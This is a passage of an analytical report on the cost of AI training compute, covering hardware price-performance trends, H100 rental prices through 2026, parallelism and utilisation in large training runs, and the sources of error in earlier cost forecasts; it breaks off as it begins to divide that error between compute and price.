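Faster chips and shorter number formats make training cheaper only if sellers pass some of the gain on to buyers. The forecasts therefore needed a single figure for the yearly growth in computation per dollar. Published estimates range from about 15% to 78% a year, mostly because they cover different periods, chips, number formats and kinds of price.

### Measured trends

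Carey took both ends of his range from AI Impacts. The fast end is the long-run rate in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The slow end comes from *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which used two sets of GPU data: launch prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia, and old price and benchmark tables from the testing site Passmark.

Epoch AI has since measured the trend three times. In 2022, it studied 470 GPUs of all kinds. Its 2023 hardware study focused on chips that researchers had used for machine learning. For its 2026 series, it estimated quarterly purchases of each AI chip since 2023 and divided the chips' combined performance by the money spent on them.

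| Data | Period | Number format | Price basis | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, computers in general | 25 years to 2015 | Mixed | Mixed | 78% | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs on Wikipedia | 8 to 10 years to 2017 | FP32 | Launch price | 15% to 26% | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs on Passmark | 2011–2017 | Benchmark score | Price at the time | 21% | 3.7 years |
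| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Purchase price | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 26 machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Purchase price | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release price, or rent minus an assumed 40% profit, adjusted for inflation | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | Peak rate times number of bits | Purchase price, weighted by spending, in 2025 dollars | 49% | 1.7 years |

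At 49% a year, a dollar buys ten times as much computation after 5.8 years (log 10 ÷ log 1.49). Carey's range for a tenfold gain was 4 to 12 years, which implies yearly rates of 21% to 78%, and 49% is near the middle of those rates. It is slightly faster than the most optimistic rate Lohn and Musser plotted, a doubling every two years, which takes 6.6 years to produce a tenfold gain. Using 49% in their calculation delays the date when one training run would cost as much as US GDP from June 2026 to July 2027.

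None of the measurements supports a constant price, which Thompson and colleagues assumed throughout and Lohn and Musser used as their starting case.

### Why the measurements differ

The rate of improvement depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch's 2022 data, computation per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. The last rate amounts to a tenfold gain in 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range for 2017. That makes sense, since AI Impacts also looked for the cheapest computation on the market.

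The figure for machine-learning GPUs may be too optimistic. As laboratories' budgets grew, they could move up to better chips, and this would look like hardware progress in data that include only the chips they used. The estimate is also based on just 26 GPUs, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI concluded that the most reliable estimate was 2.5 years, which Ajeya Cotra had also assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI progress.

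The 2026 series moves in jumps because it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. Most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, whose estimated price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000. Blackwell chips then accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. The 49% annual growth rate comes from a line fitted through a flat stretch and a steep rise. Epoch's uncertainty range is 36% to 66%, so a doubling every 2.3 years is still possible.

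Most of the older measurements use 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and therefore leave out matrix units. In a 2019 analysis for AI Impacts, Bergal found that computation per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16, and every 1.8 years for FP16 multiply-adds, the operation that matrix units perform. Epoch's 2022 estimate of the FP16 doubling time was 2.3 years, not significantly different from its FP32 estimate. Epoch doubted Bergal's 1.8-year figure, which was based on nine data points.

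For the 2026 series, Epoch AI avoided choosing a number format by multiplying each chip's peak rate by the number of bits. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to 15,840 trillion bit-operations a second. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore does not score higher. Nvidia's GB300 is an exception because its 4-bit rate is six times its 16-bit rate, rather than four times, so its 4-bit score is 1.5 times its 16-bit score.

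Epoch appears to have used the 4-bit rate. It reports that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. The published peak rates give a factor of about 107 if the GB300 runs in 16-bit and about 160 if it runs in 4-bit. The choice of rate matters because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. With the GB300's 16-bit rate, the same fit gives growth of about 40% a year, almost exactly a doubling every two years, instead of 49%.

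A comparison over a longer period gives the same result. The GB300 is 107 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. Its performance per dollar is about 19 times as high, a gain of 39% a year over nine years. Epoch's figure of 37 times amounts to 49% a year, and most of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. The 49% rate is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the adjustment, the rate is 45% a year, or tenfold in 6.2 years. The lower rate is the fairer comparison because Carey's spending limits were not adjusted for inflation either.

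### Margins and other costs

The H100 performs 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100, but in early 2023 it cost about 2.5 times as much, so a dollar bought only 1.27 times as much performance. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price offset about four-fifths of the performance gain. From the P100 to the GB300, higher prices offset a little over a third of the gain.

The silicon wafer area for an H100 costs under $200, less than 1% of the chip's 2023 price of $30,000. The rest covers memory, packaging, defective chips, design and Nvidia's profit.

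Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners to make them, so their costs give some idea of what accelerators cost without Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that, at those costs, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much. Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much, so Google got about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as a company that bought GB300s.

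The comparison makes Google's and Amazon's computing look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out their design costs and the margin they charge when they rent the chips to others. It still shows that the price of computing depends on who is buying. Carey recognised that a forecast based on public prices overstates the cost for a company with its own chips.

Accelerators are also only part of the cost. For leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that other server components made up 15% to 22% of the total, the network connecting the servers 9% to 13%, and energy 2% to 6%. An H100 rated at 700 watts uses 7 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity therefore explains little of the price of computing, although a power shortage can keep chips from going into service.

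Scarcity lets sellers keep more of the gain. Lohn and Musser warned in 2022 that computing might become more expensive if demand outgrew supply. The chip shortage had already pushed GPU prices to two or three times their normal retail level. During the next shortage, in 2023 and 2024, server makers greatly increased their margins, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent.

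### The rent of an H100 from 2023 to 2026

Rental prices combine all these costs and margins. The H100 is a useful chip to follow because cloud companies have rented it out since 2023 and it was still in heavy demand in late 2026.

The price of renting an H100 GPU mostly fell for more than two years. In spring 2023, Amazon's list price was about $7.50 an hour for each GPU and Google's was over $11, according to the cloud-management company emma (2026). Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June 2025. By the end of that year, Amazon and Google charged $3 to $4 an hour, and smaller clouds charged $1.49 to $2.99, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*.

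The price rose, although most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 28% less computation on the same chip than it had five months earlier. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, so for them the price had stayed constant, as Lohn and Musser assumed in their starting case.

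A memory shortage contributed to the increase. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of server memory were four to five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers then raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had increased. Some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new data centres because they no longer expected to earn enough, which left fewer chips to rent just as demand was growing quickly. The price of the H100 rose even though those chips were already built and their memory already paid for.

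It is hard to say how much of the rise came from memory and how much from demand, partly because the price series disagree. SemiAnalysis reports the sharpest rise in the first quarter of 2026, but Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, recorded a fall in that quarter. In Ornn's data, the H100's price dropped to about 23% below its January level before recovering, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Ornn tracks hourly rents, while SemiAnalysis tracks long contracts. Ornn also has a commercial interest in the rental market, so its account of the shortage calls for some caution.

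By the second half of 2026, both kinds of price were higher. Jeong (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that Ornn's price for an H100 was $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's figures for the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the H100's rise since January at 35%, while iXBT puts it at 54%. The lower figure is probably safer. iXBT reports that prices rose by 9% to 143%, depending on the chip, but Asianet gives the same range for how far prices exceeded their expected level after depreciation.

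The measured price of renting an H100 also depends on whether it comes from completed rentals or advertised rates. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, Narahari (2026) found a much wider range of on-demand prices, from about $2 to $12 an hour, with the highest at the largest cloud companies.

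Nebius, one of the specialist clouds, raised its list prices on 1 October 2026. It charged 17% more for an H100, 21% more for a B300 and about 41% more for server memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An H100 now cost $4.50 an hour and a B300 $9.50. At these prices, a dollar bought only 8% more 16-bit arithmetic on the B300 than on an H100, a chip three years older:

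- H100: 990 trillion operations a second ÷ $4.50 = 220 trillion for each dollar of hourly rent
- B300: 2,250 trillion operations a second ÷ $9.50 = 237 trillion for each dollar of hourly rent

At Epoch's purchase prices, the newer generation provided about 55% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar at the end of 2025. Nebius's higher rents offset most of that advantage for its customers. They gained more if they could use 4-bit arithmetic or needed the B300's larger memory.

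Epoch AI's trend does not include the 2026 rise in prices. Its dashboard still gave growth of 49% a year in November 2026, but the data behind that figure end in 2025. The series also uses one fixed purchase price for most chips, so it would not show an existing chip becoming more expensive.

### The cost of a petaflop/s-day

Lohn and Musser assumed full utilisation when they priced a petaflop/s-day at $450. A similar calculation for an H100 in October 2026 uses a rent of $2.74 an hour and a peak rate of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It assumes 40% utilisation, because real training runs reach between 20% and 70% of the peak rate, according to Epoch AI.

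1. At full speed, the chip performs 990 × 10^12 × 3,600 = 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.
2. At 40% utilisation, it performs 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.
3. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so it takes 60.6 hours on one chip.
4. The cost is 60.6 × $2.74 = $166.

A utilisation of 40% would raise Lohn and Musser's $450 to $1,125. The table compares several chips and prices on both assumptions.

| Chip and kind of price | Rent per chip-hour | Cost per petaflop/s-day at full utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
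|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3, Google list price, 2021 | $2.00 | $450 | $1,125 |
| A100, Google list price, 2021 | $2.94 | $226 | $565 |
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $41 | $103 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $57 | $142 |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $66 | $166 |
| H100, Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $109 | $273 |
| B300, Nebius list price, October 2026 | $9.50 | $101 | $253 |

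At equal utilisation, a petaflop/s-day cost about a seventh as much in October 2026 as in Lohn and Musser's calculation (450 ÷ 66 = 6.8). The A100, already available when they wrote, would have halved their figure. Compared with the A100, the cost fell 3.4-fold in about five years, so a dollar bought roughly 28% more computation each year.

The result depends heavily on the end date. At the contract price of October 2025, the cost of computation had fallen 5.5-fold from the A100's level in four years, so computation per dollar had grown 53% a year. After a year of higher prices, the average fell to 28%. Both figures probably overstate the hardware's improvement, since they compare Google's list price in 2021 with the lower prices that specialist clouds charged later. At Nebius's list price for a B300, the improvement over the A100 is only 2.2-fold, or about 18% a year.

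Owning the chips can be much cheaper than renting them. A $26,000 H100 costs $0.99 an hour if its owner spreads the price over three years of continuous use, and $0.49 over six years. The owner also has to pay for servers, networking, electricity and buildings, but a large company that keeps its chips busy can avoid some of the increase in rental prices.

At $166 each, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would have cost about $600,000 in October 2026, compared with Lohn and Musser's realistic estimate of $4.6 million for the original run. This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit on an H100 at the same utilisation could roughly halve the cost. Utilisation matters as much as any of the differences in price, since a petaflop/s-day on the same H100 costs $95 at 70% utilisation and $332 at 20%.

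## Larger clusters and faster links

Renting 10,000 H100s costs ten times as much per hour as renting 1,000, and at the same utilisation the larger cluster does ten times as much work. Adding GPUs therefore raises training compute and cost in proportion and leaves the price per operation unchanged. The forecasters got this right; Lohn and Musser, for example, assumed the same price per petaflop/s-day for runs of any size.

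Slow links between chips raise the price of an operation because a laboratory also pays for the time its chips spend waiting for one another. At worst, adding chips no longer shortens a training run, and training compute stops growing however much money is available. Lohn and Musser took this possibility seriously, calling the management of traffic between chips "arguably the main impediment" to building larger models.

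### Dividing a model among chips

Just storing a large model during training takes many chips. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, count 20 bytes of memory for each parameter in mixed-precision training: 6 for the weight in two formats, 6 for its gradient, and 8 for two running averages that guide the updates. Their model, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, has 530 billion parameters. Training it therefore takes 10.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 133 A100s.

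In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to divide the work of training across GPUs.

Data parallelism uses several complete copies of the model:

1. The software gives each copy a different part of the batch, the set of examples that the model processes before it updates its weights.
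2. Each copy calculates gradients from its own examples.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each copy makes the same update, so all of them stay identical.

In data parallelism, copies of the model exchange gradients only once per batch, but a batch of 1,536 examples can be split among at most 1,536 copies. GPT-3 used batches of about that size, but OpenAI trained it on roughly 10,000 GPUs, so data parallelism alone would not have been enough to use them all.

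Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Suppose a layer multiplies the input (1, 2) by a matrix with the columns (1, 1) and (0, 2), then multiplies the two results by 2 and 5 respectively and adds the products.

1. One chip holds the first column and calculates 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Another holds the second column and calculates 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4.
2. The first chip multiplies its result by 2 and gets 6. The second multiplies its result by 5 and gets 20.
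3. The layer's output is 6 + 20 = 26, so the chips have to exchange their numbers and add them before the next step.

In the layers of a language model, the chips make four such exchanges for every group of examples, two on the way forward through the network and two on the way back.

Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The software cuts the batch into micro-batches. While the second stage works on the first micro-batch, the first stage starts on the next one. Each stage sends its results to the following stage and later receives gradients back, so there is little traffic. But the stages stand idle while the line fills and empties. With p stages and m micro-batches, they work for this share of the time:

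efficiency = m ÷ (m + p − 1)

Four stages are busy 73% of the time with 8 micro-batches (8 ÷ 11) and 91% with 32. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. Two groups per chip halve the idle time but double the traffic between stages.

### Why some traffic stays inside a server

Megatron-Turing used all three methods. Each copy of the model had 35 pipeline stages of three layers. Each stage ran on one server, with its matrices split across the server's eight GPUs, so a copy used 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs. With eight copies and a batch of 1,920 text sequences, each copy processed 240. The table applies the traffic formulas of Narayanan and colleagues to this layout, with all numbers in 16-bit format.

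| Method | What a GPU sends | Amount per batch | Time at 25 gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer | 423 GB | 17 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results and gradients at the edges of its stage | 5 GB | 0.2 seconds |
| Data parallelism | Gradients for its own share of the parameters | 7 GB | 0.3 seconds |

The last column uses the speed of the links between servers, which carried 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second for each GPU. Nvidia rates NVLink, its connection between the GPUs inside a server, at 300 gigabytes a second in each direction on an A100. At that speed, the tensor-parallel traffic takes about 1.4 seconds. Sending it between servers would have added at least 15 seconds to a batch that took about 60. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers.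 *GLM-130B* (2022), a report on a Chinese-English language model, also cites the loss of utilisation across servers as a reason to limit tensor parallelism.

A poor layout can waste most of a cluster's computing capacity. Narayanan and colleagues compared their combination with ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism that spreads the parameters over all the GPUs and fetches each layer's parameters when that layer runs. They tested both on a model the size of GPT-3, using the same batch size, and estimated how long a full training run would take.

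| GPUs | Days with ZeRO-3 alone | Days with the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 74 | 23 |

With ZeRO-3, going from 768 to 1,536 GPUs would have doubled the cost without shortening training by even a day. With the combined layout, the same 1,536 GPUs would have finished in less than a third of the time, and so at less than a third of the cost. Lohn and Musser were right to worry about traffic jams, but this paper, which they cited, also described a way to avoid them.

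Lohn and Musser's own example of a highly parallel run contains an error. They write that Megatron-Turing used 4,480 GPUs and that eight copies ran at once on 280 GPUs each, but 8 × 280 is only 2,240. According to Smith and colleagues, 4,480 is the number of GPUs in Selene, the Nvidia supercomputer on which they trained the model. They timed it on three different parts of that machine:

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per batch | Teraflop/s per GPU | Share of peak |
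|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 | 40% |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 | 39% |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 | 36% |

Using 50% more GPUs cut the time per batch by 26% and raised its cost by 11%. Slow links caused only part of the loss in efficiency. Each copy also had fewer sequences to process, so the pipeline spent a larger share of its time filling and emptying. With one sequence per micro-batch, the formula above implies that this effect alone would have lowered the rate from 126 to 119 teraflop/s.

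### Utilisation in documented runs

Utilisation figures are comparable only if they count the same operations. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results during the forward pass through the network and recalculate them during the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a run that repeats the whole forward pass does four units of work instead of three, and only three-quarters of its operations are useful. *GLM-130B* reports that its model reached 43.3% of peak counting all operations and three-quarters of that, 32.5%, counting only the useful ones.

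In a test of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues reached 163 teraflop/s per GPU, or 52% of peak. Both figures include repeated operations, and without them utilisation was about 39%. The training total of 42,000 petaflop/s-days that Lohn and Musser took from the same paper also includes repeated operations, and would be about 31,000 without them.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures for a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the figure for an earlier Meta model, and *MLSYSIM* (2026) repeats Google's figures for PaLM.

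| Run | Chips | Share of peak, all operations | Share of peak, useful operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing (2021) | 2,240 A100s | 40% | 30% |
| Trillion-parameter test (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 52% | 39% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 58% | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | | 49% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100s | | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B with long texts (2024) | 16,384 H100s | | 38% |

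Utilisation did not fall as clusters grew. Meta used more than five times as many GPUs as Narayanan and colleagues and achieved slightly higher utilisation. The drop from 43% to 41% within Meta's own run came from dividing the same batch among twice as many copies of the model. *Megatron-LM* (2019) had reported 15.1 petaflop/s on 512 GPUs, about 23% of peak. Epoch AI found that utilisation across 22 models rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but the uncertainty range includes no growth.

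*MegaScale* (2024), a ByteDance paper on training with more than 10,000 GPUs, still calls communication between chips the major bottleneck. ByteDance's engineers had chips send data while they were calculating, which raised the share of computing capacity doing useful work from 47.7% to 53.9% and made each operation about 11% cheaper.

In Meta's cluster, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times, compared with 35 times for network switches and cables.

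Lohn and Musser also reported that some experts doubted whether models like GPT-3 could use much more parallelism than they already did. Llama 3's training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 440,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly 120 times as much as GPT-3's. Lohn and Musser had estimated 450,000 petaflop/s-days for a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and expected its training to take 7,600 GPUs a year. At the rate Meta reported for its 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3's training would take about 67 days.

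Lohn and Musser were writing about larger models, though, and Llama 3 has fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing. Meta used the additional compute mainly to train on more text. From its scaling laws, it calculated that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens were best for its compute budget, so it chose the model's size for learning efficiency rather than to limit network traffic. Training on more text makes a run longer, but the software doesn't have to split the model into more pieces, which helped laboratories avoid part of the problem that Lohn and Musser described.

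*MLSYSIM*, a software model of AI clusters published in July 2026, still uses Llama 3 as its test case for training at production scale. The utilisation figures in the table stop at 16,384 chips, and the largest cluster of early 2025 had more than ten times as many, so the figures do not show that a run on 200,000 chips would be equally efficient.

### Link speeds and fast domains

Links have sped up less than the chips they connect. Bandwidth between servers doubled from 200 gigabits a second per GPU in Selene to 400 in Meta's cluster, while the GPUs' peak 16-bit rate rose 3.2-fold. An A100 could do about 12,500 operations in the time it took to send one byte to another server, and an H100 can do about 19,800. The H100 therefore has to do 1.6 times as much arithmetic per byte sent to stay equally busy. Since useful utilisation did not fall, better layouts and software must have made up the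 difference.

According to Nvidia's specifications, NVLink's total bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions, rose from 600 gigabytes a second on the A100 to 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on Blackwell chips. The increase from the H100 to Blackwell was almost as large, proportionally, as the increase in 16-bit arithmetic speed.

The number of GPUs that share these fast connections has grown more abruptly. Selene and Meta's cluster both had eight per server, while Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the NVL72, connects 72. This lets engineers split a layer over more GPUs without using the slower network, or use fewer pipeline stages, which reduces idle time. Google's TPUs were already connected in much larger groups. PaLM's 6,144 chips formed two groups of 3,072, linked by an ordinary data-centre network.

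Meta's network shows that a cluster does not need equally fast links everywhere. Each of its eight sections connected 3,072 GPUs at full speed, but the links between sections had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all GPUs to communicate at full speed at once. Meta kept tensor parallelism inside the servers and used the outermost links for data parallelism, because copies of the model can send much of their data in advance while they calculate. Buying less capacity between sections saves money without necessarily leaving chips idle.

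### Sources of growth in training compute

Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three factors. The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Factor | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
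| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch finds when it measures training compute directly, because data on one or more factors is missing for many models.

The speed of the chips in the largest runs grew at exactly the pace of Moore's law, which accounted for about a quarter of the growth in compute. Only this factor can make an operation cheaper. The other two, the number of chips and the length of the runs, multiply the chip-days that a laboratory has to pay for, which rose 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). Thompson and colleagues were therefore mostly right that additional compute came from running more machines for longer.

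In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they started operating.

| Characteristic of leading AI supercomputers | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit performance | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
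| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 |
| Power requirement | 2.0 |

In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and the system needed about 300 megawatts of power. Its peak 16-bit performance was 57 times Summit's, because it had 7.2 times as many chips and each was 7.9 times as fast.

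The performance of leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and their cost by a factor of 1.9, so a dollar bought about 32% more performance each year (2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.32). For individual chips, 16-bit performance per dollar improved slightly faster. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about 70% of the growth in cluster performance and cheaper computation for the rest. The cost figures are rough, since Pilz and colleagues had to estimate most prices, and their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

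Training compute grew faster than the performance of the machines because companies also ran each training run for longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew threefold a year, counting the best performance in any format from 8 to 32 bits. Training runs became 1.4 times as long each year, and together these account for the observed 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute (3.0 × 1.4). The largest company-owned machines could consistently deliver about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Companies also used these machines for experiments and for serving customers, but the comparison suggests that they could have done larger training runs than they did.

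By November 2026, according to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

### The growth rate that laboratories achieved

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's trend. Lohn and Musser wrote that OpenAI's trend had continued almost uninterrupted until GPT-3. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found instead that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year.

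The date and size of the slowdown depend on whether the data include AlphaGo Zero, the last point in OpenAI's original trend. Epoch left it and a related program out of its preferred estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. With both included, growth looks faster before 2018 and slows to 3.3-fold afterwards, so much of the steepness of OpenAI's trend came from AlphaGo Zero.

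Epoch suggests that early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly on existing machines. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed new, large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

The two growth rates soon led to very different amounts of compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have led to a training run of 10^25 FLOP by then. The trend that Lohn and Musser extrapolated would have led to one of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 80 times as much as GPT-4.

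### The useful length of a run

A laboratory can raise training compute without buying more chips by training for longer, but waiting also has a benefit. Chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so a run that starts later can learn more in each month. Suppose a laboratory must release a model on a fixed date and keeps the same hardware and algorithms throughout the run. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the amount of effective training from a run of T years is proportional to:

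T × e^(−gT)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. Their product is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Effective training compared with the best length |
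|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 36 months | 17% |

Any training run length between six months and a year is nearly as good as the best length. Progress in algorithms is the main limit on how long a run should be. If algorithms stopped improving and hardware kept its pace, the best length would be more than three years. Epoch's uncertainty range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, partly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary from twofold to sixfold a year. Laboratories can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that hardware stays fixed.

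Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, Epoch expects training time to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4).

Laboratories could maintain the fivefold pace by adding chips faster. Using twice as many chips for half as long costs about the same at rental prices if utilisation doesn't fall. But it requires a larger cluster, so fast links and the supply of chips will matter more once runs stop getting longer.

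### The supply of accelerators

Lohn and Musser argued that even unlimited money could not keep OpenAI's trend going, because there would not be enough chips. They estimated how many accelerators reached data centres each year in four steps:

1. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia's share was 15.23%, which makes about 75 million a year.
2. Data centres provided 37% of Nvidia's revenue.
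3. If they also received 37% of its GPUs, that makes 28 million a year.
4. Nvidia had about 80% of the market for data-centre accelerators, so the total was about 35 million.

The third step is wrong because data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. If they cost 20 times as much, they could bring in 37% of the revenue with less than 3% of the units, or about 2 million a year. Lohn and Musser acknowledged in a footnote that their figure was probably much too high.

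They then assumed that accelerators last three years, which gives a stock of 105 million, each sustaining the 163 teraflop/s that Narayanan and colleagues had measured. Running all of them for three years would produce about 1.9 × 10^10 petaflop/s-days. Under OpenAI's trend, a training run would reach that size in December 2025. That run would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every accelerator in every data centre.

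The real supply was far smaller. According to Epoch AI, TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, about 3 to 6 percent of 35 million. This count leaves out other accelerators, and an H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 that Lohn and Musser assumed, so the gap in computing power was smaller than the gap in units.

The systems in the United States, China and the European Union that Pilz and colleagues recorded had a combined 16-bit peak of 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in March 2025. Their dataset covers about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced until 2025, which suggests a world total of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Lohn and Musser's 105 million chips would have had 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the A100's peak rate. By this rough comparison, the world had only about a third as much computing capacity in early 2025 as they assumed for the end of 2022.

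This error made their forecast too optimistic about how long the trend could last. The supply would have run out about eleven months sooner for every tenfold reduction in chips. Their assumption that shipments would stay constant had the opposite effect, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But no plausible growth in supply could have kept up for long with a trend of 11.5-fold a year.

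The largest training runs grew much more slowly, so laboratories did not run out of chips in this way. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 equal about 1% of TSMC's output of that chip in 2024. If the largest run starts at 1% of supply, and training compute grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of supply doubles every year and reaches 100% in a little under seven years. The share grows more slowly while runs are still getting longer. Epoch estimates that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so manufacturers would have to start expanding well before a single run needed most of their output.

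## How much of the error came from hardware

If the trend that Lohn and Musser extrapolated had continued, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have cost as much as the United States produces in a year. The most expensive run with a published estimate cost about half a billion dollars. Only two things can account for the difference, because the cost of a run is the amount of compute multiplied by its price:

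extrapolated cost ÷ actual cost = (extrapolated compute ÷ actual compute) × (assumed price ÷ actual price)

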